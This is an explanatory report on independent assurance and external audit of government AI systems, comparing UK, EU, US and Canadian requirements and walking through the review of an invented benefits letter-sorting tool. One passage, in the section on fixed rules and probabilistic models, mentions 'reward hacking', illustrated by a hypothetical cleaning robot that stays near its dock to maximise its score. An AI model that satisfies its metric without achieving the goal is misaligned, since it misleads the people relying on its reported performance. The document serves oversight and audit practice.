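# Independent Assurance and External Audit of Government AI Systems: Evidence, Access and Limits

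## What independent assurance of a government AI system means

Independent assurance of a government AI system is a reasoned conclusion, by someone outside the teams that built and run the system, about how far a public body can rely on it for a stated use. Departments test the AI they build or buy, and mostly judge the results themselves. A parliament, a court or a person whose benefit claim has been rejected may want independent grounds for trusting those results.

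In the United Kingdom, the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of people who test software for public bodies, has written a shared framework for testing and assuring AI. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the Central Digital and Data Office, reports that the framework began with a workshop in March 2025 and had a beta version that June. The community's chair, who leads quality engineering at the Government Digital Service, wrote the post. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) offers public bodies that develop or buy AI a minimum baseline for testing it, from the first plans through to monitoring after launch. The framework is voluntary. Departments can adapt it, choose their own tools and test low-risk systems less extensively, but existing law still applies in full.

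Boban lists external assessors last among his intended readers, after product managers, data scientists, lawyers and operations staff, with the qualifier "where applicable". Their task is to provide independent assurance by reviewing the evidence the others have produced. He raises external audit before deployment as a possibility for high-risk systems. The framework's review log lists test engineers and other specialists from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions, NHS England and elsewhere, but nobody from an audit office. That may be why the document covers producing evidence in much more detail than how an outsider should judge it.

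The NHS Business Services Authority's page *Testing AI* mentions plans for its own test framework, modelled on this one. For *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) read the framework alongside 36 other UK and EU documents and found that the UK ones emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI. She found no universal process of independent approval for a system that does ordinary classification.

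### From testing to assurance

Boban describes a chain in which testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, and assurance gives confidence in the system. Suppose a department builds a model that flags benefit claims likely to contain undeclared income. Testers run it on 1,000 old claims for which investigators already know the answer, and it gets 60 wrong. Evaluators then ask whether a 6% error rate is good enough for this purpose, whether the mistakes fall mostly on the self-employed, and what happens to a claimant whom the model flags by mistake. Assurance is the final conclusion, which might be that the department can rely on the model to choose which claims an officer reads first, but not to stop a payment.

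Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its result and how far the result applies to their own setting, as well as the score. Another office may use the same system on different data, and its staff may check the output more or less closely.

The framework uses "testing" and "evaluation" in two ways. Boban also uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including its interfaces and data flows, and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it, and the CDDO post repeats that split. The two words therefore sometimes distinguish stages of the work and sometimes distinguish what is being checked. The distinction between stages matters more to an assessor, because a department can hand over a thorough set of results on both the model and the system without having decided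 what would count as good enough.

"Assurance" also has competing meanings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which tests its own method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, distinguishes assurance from audit. It defines an audit as a search for problems in a system's outcomes, mainly after deployment. Assurance also examines how the system was built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. Public auditors instead use "audit" for the work they do and "assurance" for the confidence a reader can take from it, which may be limited.

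### Fixed rules and probabilistic models

How firm that confidence can be depends a good deal on the kind of system. Boban distinguishes four:

- A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote down.
- A machine-learned system derives its own rules from data, as the claims model does.
- A generative system produces new text, images or audio. GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot that helps people find information in more than 700,000 pages of government web content, is one.
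- An agentic system pursues a goal by taking actions with some independence. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes a planned agent that could, after a house move, update the address on a driving licence and register the person with a new doctor. National roll-out could start in late 2027.

Boban gives the example of a rule that opens a benefit to people with income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. A tester can check the rule with cases at its limits. A claimant with an income of £19,999 and savings of £4,999 should qualify, and one with an income of exactly £20,000 should not. A few more cases cover the savings limit, claimants who fail both conditions and forms with a missing figure. Boban describes the result of such testing as near-certainty about how each rule behaves.

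The claims model weighs many features of a claim together, and nobody specified the point at which its answer should change. Testers can measure its error rate across a population of claims, 60 in 1,000, but an officer cannot use that rate to identify which of tomorrow's flags is wrong. A correct answer for one claimant does not guarantee a correct answer for the next, however similar the two look on paper. The rate can also change if different people start to claim, which is one form of drift. Because any rate measured on a sample carries sampling error, testers can at most state, in Boban's formula, a level of confidence that performance meets a threshold.

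Daniel Lambauer, writing around 2021 for the UK's National Audit Office (NAO), observed that his colleagues were used to auditing traditional algorithms because their basis is usually transparent. With machine learning, he wrote, outsiders cannot always be certain what rules the machine will learn. His example of a traditional algorithm was the model that determined A-level exam results in the summer of 2020. Ministers abandoned those results within days, which shows that an algorithm can be transparent to auditors and still be unfit for use.

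A probabilistic model can still be predictable. The Australian Government's *Evaluate*, part of its technical standard for AI, distinguishes systems that give no exact value from non-deterministic systems, which may return different outputs for the same input. The claims model could return the same flag for the same claim every time and still be wrong in 6% of cases. Many generative systems both make errors and vary their outputs. Yorke had a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic five times with the same settings, and 65 questions changed topic at least once.

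Agents add a further difficulty because an assessor has to judge a course of action as well as an answer. Boban warns of "reward hacking", in which a system satisfies the measure of its goal without achieving the goal itself. His hypothetical example is a cleaning robot that stays near its charging dock because the scoring happens to reward it. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* treats continuous evaluation as essential for agents. Australia's main standard also directs testers to check whether a system keeps learning while in use, since one that does can change its behaviour without a new version to test.

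### Criteria, levels of assurance and evidence

Public auditors had settled the general form of an assurance conclusion long before they began auditing machine learning. Under *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), published by INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, every audit has at least three parties: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users of the report. For the claims model, these might be the NAO, the department and Parliament.

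An auditor needs criteria, the benchmarks against which to judge a system. They can come from law, a standard or good practice, and the users must be able to see them. "The model should be fair" is hard to audit, but "the rate of wrong flags should not differ between men and women by more than two percentage points" can serve as a criterion, although someone must still justify the two-point limit. Agreed criteria for AI are scarce. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records one proposal to keep AI audits as close as possible to yes-or-no questions because auditors might be liable for false assurance. Where no consensus standard exists, NTIA expects audits to weigh many factors, so it considers disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical. The NAO and the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany,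 Norway and the Netherlands have tried to fill part of this gap with a catalogue, presented in the NAO's *AI auditing tool*, that turns AI risks into checklists covering governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, change control and live operation.

INTOSAI recognises two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures the subject matter and the auditor gathers evidence to check its account. In direct reporting, the auditor chooses the criteria and measures the subject matter. Boban's assessor, who reviews evidence that the department has produced, is close to the first kind. But audit offices usually examine AI through special performance or compliance audits, according to *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article about the white paper from which the catalogue grew. Performance audits are normally direct reporting, so a department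 that has followed the framework fully may still face different questions from an auditor.

An auditor's conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states it positively, for example "in our opinion, the department reported the model's error rate correctly in all material respects." ("Material" means likely to influence the decisions of people who use the report.) Limited assurance rests on less work and is stated negatively, for example "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the reported rate is wrong." A minister reading quickly can miss the difference. INTOSAI holds that no audit can give absolute assurance, so the limits of a probabilistic model add to those that auditors already accept when they audit accounts.

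Either conclusion must rest on evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person, and appropriate if it is relevant, valid and reliable. A test of the claims model on 20 recent claims might be appropriate but far too small. A test on 100,000 claims would be large enough, but it would not be appropriate if all of them came from one region or if the department had since replaced the model. Adding more claims of the same sort would not fix either problem. Auditors can gather evidence by inspecting documents, interviewing staff and observing work. They can also repeat a calculation or procedure themselves, which they call re-performance.

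### Who the assessors are

People inside a department know its AI system best and can see most of it. NTIA acknowledges this advantage but considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because an organisation may be more lenient about its own failings than an outsider would be. Outside assessors differ in what authorises them, what they can demand to see and who pays them.

| Assessor | Mandate | Right of access | Who pays |
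|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Statute; usually chooses its own subjects and reports to parliament | Legal right to the audited body's records | The state, usually by a vote of parliament |
| Inspector general (United States) | Statute; oversees one agency and reports to its head and to Congress | Legal right to the agency's records | Congress |
| Private assurance firm | A contract | Whatever the contract grants | Usually the body or supplier under assessment |
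| Certification body | A published standard or a law | Whatever the scheme makes applicants supply | The applicant |
| Independent reviewer, such as an academic or a charity | Own initiative, or terms of reference | None by default | Grants, donors or whoever commissioned the review |

Audit offices have the strongest formal position. In the foreword to its AI strategy, the UK's National Audit Office (NAO, 2026) places informing trust in public-sector AI at the centre of its future role and commits to providing independent assurance over how public bodies use the technology. But the NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is for audit and risk assurance committees, which oversee a public body from within.

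Inspectors general are an in-between case because they belong to the agency they examine but are separate from its programme teams. Kim and colleagues would count them as third parties, since their definition requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would also include a colleague on another team who has no statutory backing.

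Governments can increase the number of private firms more easily than that of any other kind of assessor. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), discusses how to support a good-quality market for AI assurance. It dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026. Private assessors often have a conflict of interest because the organisation they assess is also their client.

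Certification bodies play a smaller role than their prominence in European law might suggest. The EU's AI Act provides for "notified bodies", organisations that check certain products against legal requirements before sale or use. But Yorke explains that providers assess their own systems for many of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. A public authority that puts a system into service under its own name can itself be the provider, in which case no outsider has to be involved.

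### Legal access and technical access

An assessor who has a right to see records may still not have access to the model. With black-box access, an assessor can submit claims to the model and see which ones it flags. White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and try to trace how a particular claim led to a flag. Grey-box access falls between the two. The assessor might see the score behind each flag, or the instructions that the department wrote for a language model, but not the weights.

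Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, use "auditability" to mean the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards. In this sense, a system can be less auditable than the department that runs it. An audit office may be entitled to see all of a department's documents but have only black-box access to a language model the department rents over the internet, because the department itself has no greater access. Lambauer had already warned that public bodies without the skills to build models would buy them, and might not understand how to maintain them or keep them lawful.

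Government specialists may also lack the power to demand access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced commercial models before release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), notes that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

Under INTOSAI's principles, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must give a qualified opinion, which excludes the affected items, if the gap is material but confined to those items. If the gap is also pervasive, the auditor must issue a disclaimer, giving no opinion on the system.

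## What written requirements tell developers to provide

Whether an assessor can get sufficient and appropriate evidence depends partly on what the developer had to record. The UK has a detailed but voluntary list of records to keep, while the EU, the United States and Canada have binding rules. Of these three, only Canada routinely requires an expert review that the public can read, at least in summary, before a system goes live.

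### Outputs at each stage of the UK framework

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK testing framework, gives example outputs for seven stages of a project. These examples show an assessor roughly what a careful team would have on file.

For the claims model, the first documents would be a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, and an impact assessment. The team would also write down performance targets, such as a maximum error rate or minimum values for precision (the share of flagged claims that really contain undeclared income) and recall (the share of claims with undeclared income that the model flags). The targets are probably the most useful planning documents for an outsider. If the team set a limit of 8% before testing, a measured error rate of 6% is a pass, but the assessor learns very little from the target if the team chose it after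 seeing the 6%.

At the data stage, the team measures data quality, such as the share of records with no age (2%, for example), and checks whether any group or type of case is too rare. It also writes a factsheet on the data's lineage, covering where the data came from, how the team processed them, what it filtered out and what limitations remain. With a good factsheet, an assessor can check whether the 1,000 old claims in the test were also used to train the model.

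Model development produces validation results, which show how the model performs on data held back from training. Boban gives the example of a model that reaches 92% accuracy against a target of 90%. He suggests adding the spread of results across different splits of the data, the gap in error rates between groups, and a comparison with performance on the training data. A model that scores 99% in training and 85% in validation has probably memorised its training examples. The team also documents the model's design, its inputs and the reasons for both.

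An assessor should ask which data a reported score came from. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguishes validation data, which developers also use to tune a model, from testing data, which are used to confirm its performance before release. A validation score can therefore somewhat overstate how well the model performs. The Act describes testing as an "independent evaluation", but its definition does not require anyone outside the developer to run the test.

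The main tests before launch produce several records:

- **Coverage:** the share of planned scenarios and known edge cases that the team tested.
- **Scorecard:** a result for each quality, such as accuracy, speed, security and fairness.
- **User trials:** how well staff or the public managed with the system.
- **Defect counts:** the number of faults by severity, for example five critical and 12 minor.
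- **Recommendation:** whether to launch, launch with conditions or do more work.

Boban expects the team to fix critical defects or find an acceptable workaround. If the team cannot fix an ethical or safety problem, the governance board has to accept it explicitly. That acceptance gives an assessor valuable evidence of what the department knew at launch.

Before the system goes live, the team also checks whether staff can overrule it, shut it down and reverse its decisions. The suggested measures include the time a shutdown takes and the share of AI decisions that staff override. Boban notes that a high override rate may mean that the model is poor or that staff distrust a good one. A low rate is also hard to interpret, since busy officers may simply accept the model's output.

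The deployment records include a short test of the whole workflow, speed measurements, a completed checklist and proof of approval, such as minutes or a signed form. Boban's sample checklist includes a "hashed and archived" model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file changes the fingerprint. An assessor can use it to confirm that the model in service is the one the team tested. A department that rents a model over the internet has no model file to hash, so it has to rely on the supplier's version records.

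After launch, the team measures drift by comparing recent claims with the training data and by comparing the share of claims the model now flags with an earlier baseline. The team completes the file with incident reports, repeat test results, a record of retraining and eventually a retirement plan.

Most of these outputs are percentages, counts and short statements that the team itself wrote. None of the examples is a file of the model's answers to individual test cases. An assessor who receives only "92% accuracy" cannot repeat the calculation or look for a pattern in the 8% of cases the model got wrong.

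### The roadmap's five classes of information

DSIT approached the subject from the assessor's side in its September 2025 roadmap, which lists five classes of information that an outside assurance provider may need. The UK framework's outputs match some of them better than others:

| Information in the roadmap | Closest outputs in the UK framework |
|---|---|
| Requirements that set the limits of the system's functions and use | Performance targets, risk register, list of legal requirements |
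| Inputs, such as training data, and outputs, such as answers to queries | Data factsheet, quality figures and test scores, which describe the data and answers but do not contain them |
| The algorithm that generates the model, and its parameters | Model description; an archived copy of the model if the department has one |
| Oversight and change management after launch | Drift measures, incident reports, retraining and retest records |
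| Documents on management and governance | Impact assessment, launch recommendation, approval records |

Not every assessor needs all five. DSIT says the access needed ranges from white-box access to relevant documents only, depending on the service, but it does not specify which service needs which level. A consortium of professional bodies and other organisations is supposed to work that out with assurance providers, as a basis for best-practice guidelines. The government promised to "explore levers" for putting the guidelines into practice, but that promise does not require developers to hand anything over.

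DSIT gives several reasons why developers hold information back. Some want to protect commercial secrets, some put delivery first, and some do not realise that their systems pose risks. Others do not know what an assessor needs and worry that sharing too much will create a security or privacy problem. Some have never kept records in a form they could share. Guidelines could help with uncertainty and poor record-keeping, but a supplier that wants to keep its model secret will probably share information only if a contract or law requires it.

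### Binding rules in the EU, the United States and Canada

The rules differ in who judges the evidence before launch and in how much of it anyone else sees.

| Rules | Binding? | Who checks before use | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing framework | No | The department, with external audit as an option for high-risk systems | Whatever the department shares |
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | The provider itself | Documentation for supervisors; some details in a public database |
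| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | A notified body or a public authority | The checking body examines the technical documentation |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Yes, for most federal agencies | A reviewer inside the agency | An inventory of uses and summaries of waivers |
| Canadian directive, impact levels 2 to 4 | Yes, for most federal departments | One or more experts chosen by the department | The full review or a plain-language summary |

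#### European Union

The AI Act places most testing duties on the provider, which may be the public body itself. As Yorke summarises the law, the provider of a high-risk system must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. A probabilistic threshold is a pass mark that allows for some errors. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act leaves the provider to set the level of accuracy.

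Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, under *Article 43*, published online by the European Commission, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control. In the annex describing this procedure, which INNOQ reproduces online as *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, the provider declares compliance "on its sole responsibility".

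In biometrics, the remaining area, a provider that has fully applied the official European standards or specifications can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, which is an outside assessor. Otherwise, including when no such standards or specifications exist, the provider must use a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI. It then continues to monitor the quality system.

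Providers can normally choose their notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes that role. This is the public body that enforces the product rules.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This avoids a new assessment for every small update, but it gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

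None of these high-risk duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Annex III delay covers employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other uses.

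Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. The amendments changed Article 43, but the Commission has not yet updated its online text, which may differ from the amended law in some details. Yorke's study includes the amending regulation and still describes self-assessment as the route for the relevant Annex III systems.

#### United States

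The main federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Both require agencies to follow minimum risk practices. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

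The minimum practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that systems for detecting fraud in government services are high-impact when an agency uses their output as a principal basis for such decisions. The claims model would probably be high-impact if it stopped payments. If it only set the order in which an officer read claims, an official could argue in writing that its output was not a principal basis for any decision.

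These classifications determine whether the other practices apply. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies had labelled 445, or about 12%, as high-impact.

An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment even if it cannot see the code, model or data. It can send queries to the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second method leaves the vendor in charge of the test and gives it data it could later use in training. The memorandum encourages agencies to check for such use.

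The agency must also complete an impact assessment. This covers:

- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and their fitness for that purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- costs and expected savings
- the schedule and procedures for reassessment
- the results of an independent review
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

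The independent reviewer works "within the agency" and must not have taken part in development. The reviewer could therefore come from the office that will run the system, and such a reviewer would not be an external assessor in the sense used here. The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must receive any comments. The memorandum gives the reviewer no power to stop a launch.

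Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI within national security systems. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the impact assessment or the reviewer's comments. An inspector general can still demand both under separate legal powers.

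A later memorandum from the same office directs agencies to obtain model and system cards from vendors, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The cards describe the training process, the steps taken to reduce risk, and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. Vendors must also supply user guides and rules for acceptable use. These documents give an agency more information, though the vendor still writes them. Agencies had to update their policies by 11 March 2026, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

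Caputo proposes going further by having agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an administrative action, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against established standards. Agencies would gain a legal advantage from good evidence, whereas the memorandum mainly requires them to comply. This depends on audit standards that courts can trust, and few exist yet.

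#### Canada

Canada's rules cover automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, including rule-based systems. A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire whose score places the project on one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that the level determines which safeguards apply, and that adopting them does not lower the level. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated assessment if the department significantly modifies the system.

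From level 2 upwards, the department must obtain a peer review and publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before the system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and at least two experts and two independent reports at level 4. Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society or private firms, and normally need five years' relevant experience.

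The department chooses the reviewers, and the guide recommends people from outside the department. The guide treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest but allows fair and documented payment, preferably to the reviewer's institution. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems.

The guide's list of documents covers nearly everything in DSIT's five classes. It includes source code, system design, data provenance, performance metrics, bias tests, audit trails, security assessments and procurement details. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible". They check the department's questionnaire answers and assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a review can be complete without any re-performance.

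The final report names the model version and separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, so reviewers have no veto here either. A senior official considers the report and the department's response before launch. Publication still makes the reviewers' findings harder to ignore than comments in an internal US file. However, a department can publish a summary instead of the full report if it justifies this on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property, and a summary could leave out the technical findings an assessor most needs.

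The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is the binding instrument behind the guide. Under its 2023 text, if a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test every released version for an audit or investigation, and to authorise outsiders to do so. Suppliers must deliver those versions to the department, which would be difficult for a company that only rents out its model over the internet. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and transparency among the changes.

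### What 37 UK and EU documents leave open

Yorke examined how far such requirements specify the tests themselves. Her sample contains 19 documents from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, ranging from the AI Act to the Department for Work and Pensions' AI security policy. Each had to be official, relevant to public-sector AI and current in late October 2026, and had to cover either checking AI outputs or what bodies should record or disclose. She excluded drafts and blogs but included non-binding guidance, so a "requirement" in her study is often only a recommendation.

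She collected every passage that set out an expectation and sorted them by four functions: deciding whether to use AI, building and running it, coordinating with suppliers and other bodies, and answering for the results. Within each function, she separated rules and procedures from resources such as staff, skills and money. One passage could fit several categories, and she made 4,375 placements in total. About 80% concern rules and procedures, and 20% concern resources. Placements are a crude measure, but the documents clearly contain far more about what public bodies should do than about the means to do it.

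AI coding assistants helped with the sorting, and Yorke checked every entry against its source. She reports no agreement rate with a second coder, so the finer distinctions rest largely on her judgement. The study covers what the documents require and does not establish whether anyone complies.

Her main finding is that both sets of documents call for testing before use, monitoring afterwards and retesting when a system changes, but mostly let providers and public bodies choose the metrics, reference answers and pass marks. The UK government's AI Playbook, its general guidance for departments, tells them to find objective measures but doesn't name any. The UK testing framework mentions reviewers finding more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but only as an illustration.

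A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires consistent performance, but neither specifies how much results may vary between runs.

Yorke also found that the documents seldom specify what should happen after a failed check. Under the AI Act, a public body must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks. In the UK, provisions for pausing or stopping a tool appear in guidance, not in binding rules. A UK department could therefore miss its own target, record the failure properly and keep using the system without breaching any of the testing guidance, although equality and data protection law would still apply.

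Information about purchased systems can be limited too. The UK template for public transparency records lets departments leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. The EU's rule on declaring accuracy will give public bodies more information once it applies.

### Who should set the pass mark

The case for discretion is that public bodies use AI for very different tasks, and the same error rate can be tolerable in one and unacceptable in another. A standard metric could also mislead. If 2% of claims contain undeclared income, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate but finds none of those claims. The people who run the service are usually better placed than a legislator to know which errors matter. Yorke accepts that such knowledge can justify delegation, and cites work by Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum. They favour active management by developers and users,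 backed by capable regulators and continuing scrutiny.

The objection is that the body being tested sets its own pass mark, often after it has spent money and announced a launch date. It can also choose which cases to count. In Yorke's classification experiment, leaving out the questions on which different configurations disagreed raised reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. She found nothing in the relevant passages that specifically addressed this effect. A claimant who wants to challenge the result may never learn what the pass mark was or who chose it.

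Differences between tasks justify different performance thresholds, but not setting them late or keeping them private. The AI Act requires providers to define metrics and thresholds before they test, but in most areas no outsider has to check them before launch. Canada has outside reviewers, but its review guide calls for performance metrics without mentioning thresholds fixed in advance. A rule that required both advance thresholds and outside review would let departments keep their discretion while giving assessors a fixed standard to test against.

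Yorke suggests a short assurance record to make these choices visible. It would state the intended use and why errors matter in that use, the model version and configuration, the cases tested and excluded, the results, the person responsible and anything left untested. She has not tested whether the record improves scrutiny.

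## How an assessor reviews an evidence package

Nobody has yet standardised the review of test evidence for government AI. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) surveys methods that national audit offices could use and describes one sequence that closely follows a financial audit. The auditor sets the scope, collects documents and checks them against the requirements, verifies the evidence, publishes an opinion and issues a certificate. For a probabilistic model, verification is much of the work, because a correct figure can describe an older version of the system or a convenient selection of cases.

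Take an invented department that uses AI to sort letters about benefits. The tool marks each letter as urgent (the claimant faces eviction, say, or cannot buy food) or routine, and staff read the urgent ones the same day. The department's evidence package has three headline results:

- The tool is 92% accurate, against a target of 90%.
- Its false negative rate, the share of urgent letters that it marks as routine, is 5% for claimants with no recorded disability and 9% for claimants with one.
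- It passes 98% of the tests that the team repeats after each monthly update.

The percentages come from separate illustrations in the UK testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. The department, the two groups and all the counts here are invented.

### Fix the claim, the use and the criteria

"The tool is 92% accurate" is too vague to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from a rule of professional assurance: before accepting a job, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things in advance:

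- the policy that applies, and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao devised this test for agents, but it suits a letter sorter with little change. The department's claim might become: "Version 3.2 of the tool gave the same label as our caseworkers to at least 90% of all letters received in the week of 2 March." The records would be the tool's output file, the caseworkers' labels and the mailroom's count of letters. The decision rule would also need a limit on the gap between groups. Suppose the department had set that limit at three percentage points.

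The assessor also needs to know what happens to a letter after sorting. If staff clear the routine pile within two days, a missed eviction letter causes a short delay. If the pile has a three-week backlog, the claimant may lose their home before anyone reads it. The false negative rate is the same in both cases, so the assessor should ask for the backlog figures as well.

*Pragmatic auditing* (2024), which adapts information systems auditing to machine learning, adds that both sides must know beforehand which standards, evidence and tests the audit will use and which staff the auditor will interview. This avoids arguments later, but a department that knows the exact test letters could prepare for them, so the assessor can agree the kinds of test in advance and keep the letters private.

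### Match the tested tool to the one in service

Suppose the review takes place in May. The department tested version 3.2 in March but, after two monthly updates, now uses version 3.4 to sort the mail. The 92% result therefore describes a version that is no longer in use. The 98% pass rate is more important than it looks because it is the only figure that connects the March result to the current version.

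Even when the version numbers match, the assessor should compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the deployed one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests this as a control test. But a hash of the model file does not cover the rest of the configuration. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), an audit protocol for AI agents, calls for evidence of the configuration in force at run time, including the rules and guardrails the software loaded and the machine that hosted it. A component can keep its name and version number while loading fewer rules. The assessor might therefore pick a few letters from last week and compare the settings logged for each with those in the test report.

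This is harder if the tool relies on a rented language model. Suppliers often offer an alias, a general name that they can switch to a newer model without notice. Yorke used aliases rather than dated versions in her experiment with parliamentary questions. She ran her main comparison in April 2026 and her repeat tests in September, so she could not separate the effect of different settings from any changes to the models over those five months.

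A steady accuracy figure does not show that the configuration is unchanged. Yorke used eight configurations of GPT-4o, which differed in, for example, their instructions and worked examples, to assign topics to the same 1,200 questions. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but for 24.3% of the questions, the eight configurations did not all assign the same topic.

### Map each figure to its evidence

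The assessor next lists what each figure leaves open and which document should settle it.

| Reported figure | Questions it raises | Documents that should answer them |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accuracy against a 90% target | When did the team set the target? Whose labels count as correct? Which letters did it leave out? How well would a simple rule do? | Dated performance targets, labelling instructions, data factsheet, results for each letter |
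| False negative rates of 5% and 9% | How many urgent letters came from each group? How did the team know who belonged to which? What gap had it agreed to accept, and did it try to reduce this one? | Results by group, equality or impact assessment, record of any fix, approval of the remaining gap |
| 98% pass rate on repeated tests | What counts as a pass? Do the same tests fail every month? Who decided that the failures were minor? | The test cases and their history, monthly results, defect log, release approvals |

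The results for each letter are the most useful item. Suppose the department can supply a file of them covering 2,000 letters. Of these, 400 were urgent, 300 from claimants with no recorded disability and 100 from claimants with one. The tool missed 15 urgent letters in the first group and 9 in the second. It made 160 errors in total, and the other 136 were routine letters it marked as urgent. A tool that marked every letter as routine would have been 80% accurate.

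The gap between the groups is four points, which breaks the department's limit of three. One of the UK framework's illustrations also reports a four-point gap, but another passes a system on fairness because no significant gap exceeds three points. One more correct answer in the smaller group would have brought the department within its limit, so the assessor also needs a statistical estimate of how much of the gap could be due to chance. If the team calculated the rates before it adjusted the model, the package should also contain rates calculated afterwards.

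The 98% pass rate is also odd. If the repeated tests were a random selection of letters and a pass meant a correct answer, the tool should pass about 92% of them. The higher rate suggests that the test letters are easier than ordinary mail, or that a pass means something else, such as giving the same answer as last month. A tool tested that way could repeat an old mistake every month and still pass. In the framework's illustration, the remaining 2% are "known non-critical issues". With 500 tests that would be ten failures, and the assessor should read all ten, since they might all concern evictions.

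### Check the test data and the exclusions

*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* warns that testing a model on its training data overstates its performance. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, a set of audit questions from Norway's national audit office, covers whether developers kept training, validation and test data separate and whether they had enough data to do so. An assessor can search for identical letters in the training and test sets, but should also check whether the same people appear in both. A claimant who wrote three letters about one eviction may appear in both sets even if no single letter does.

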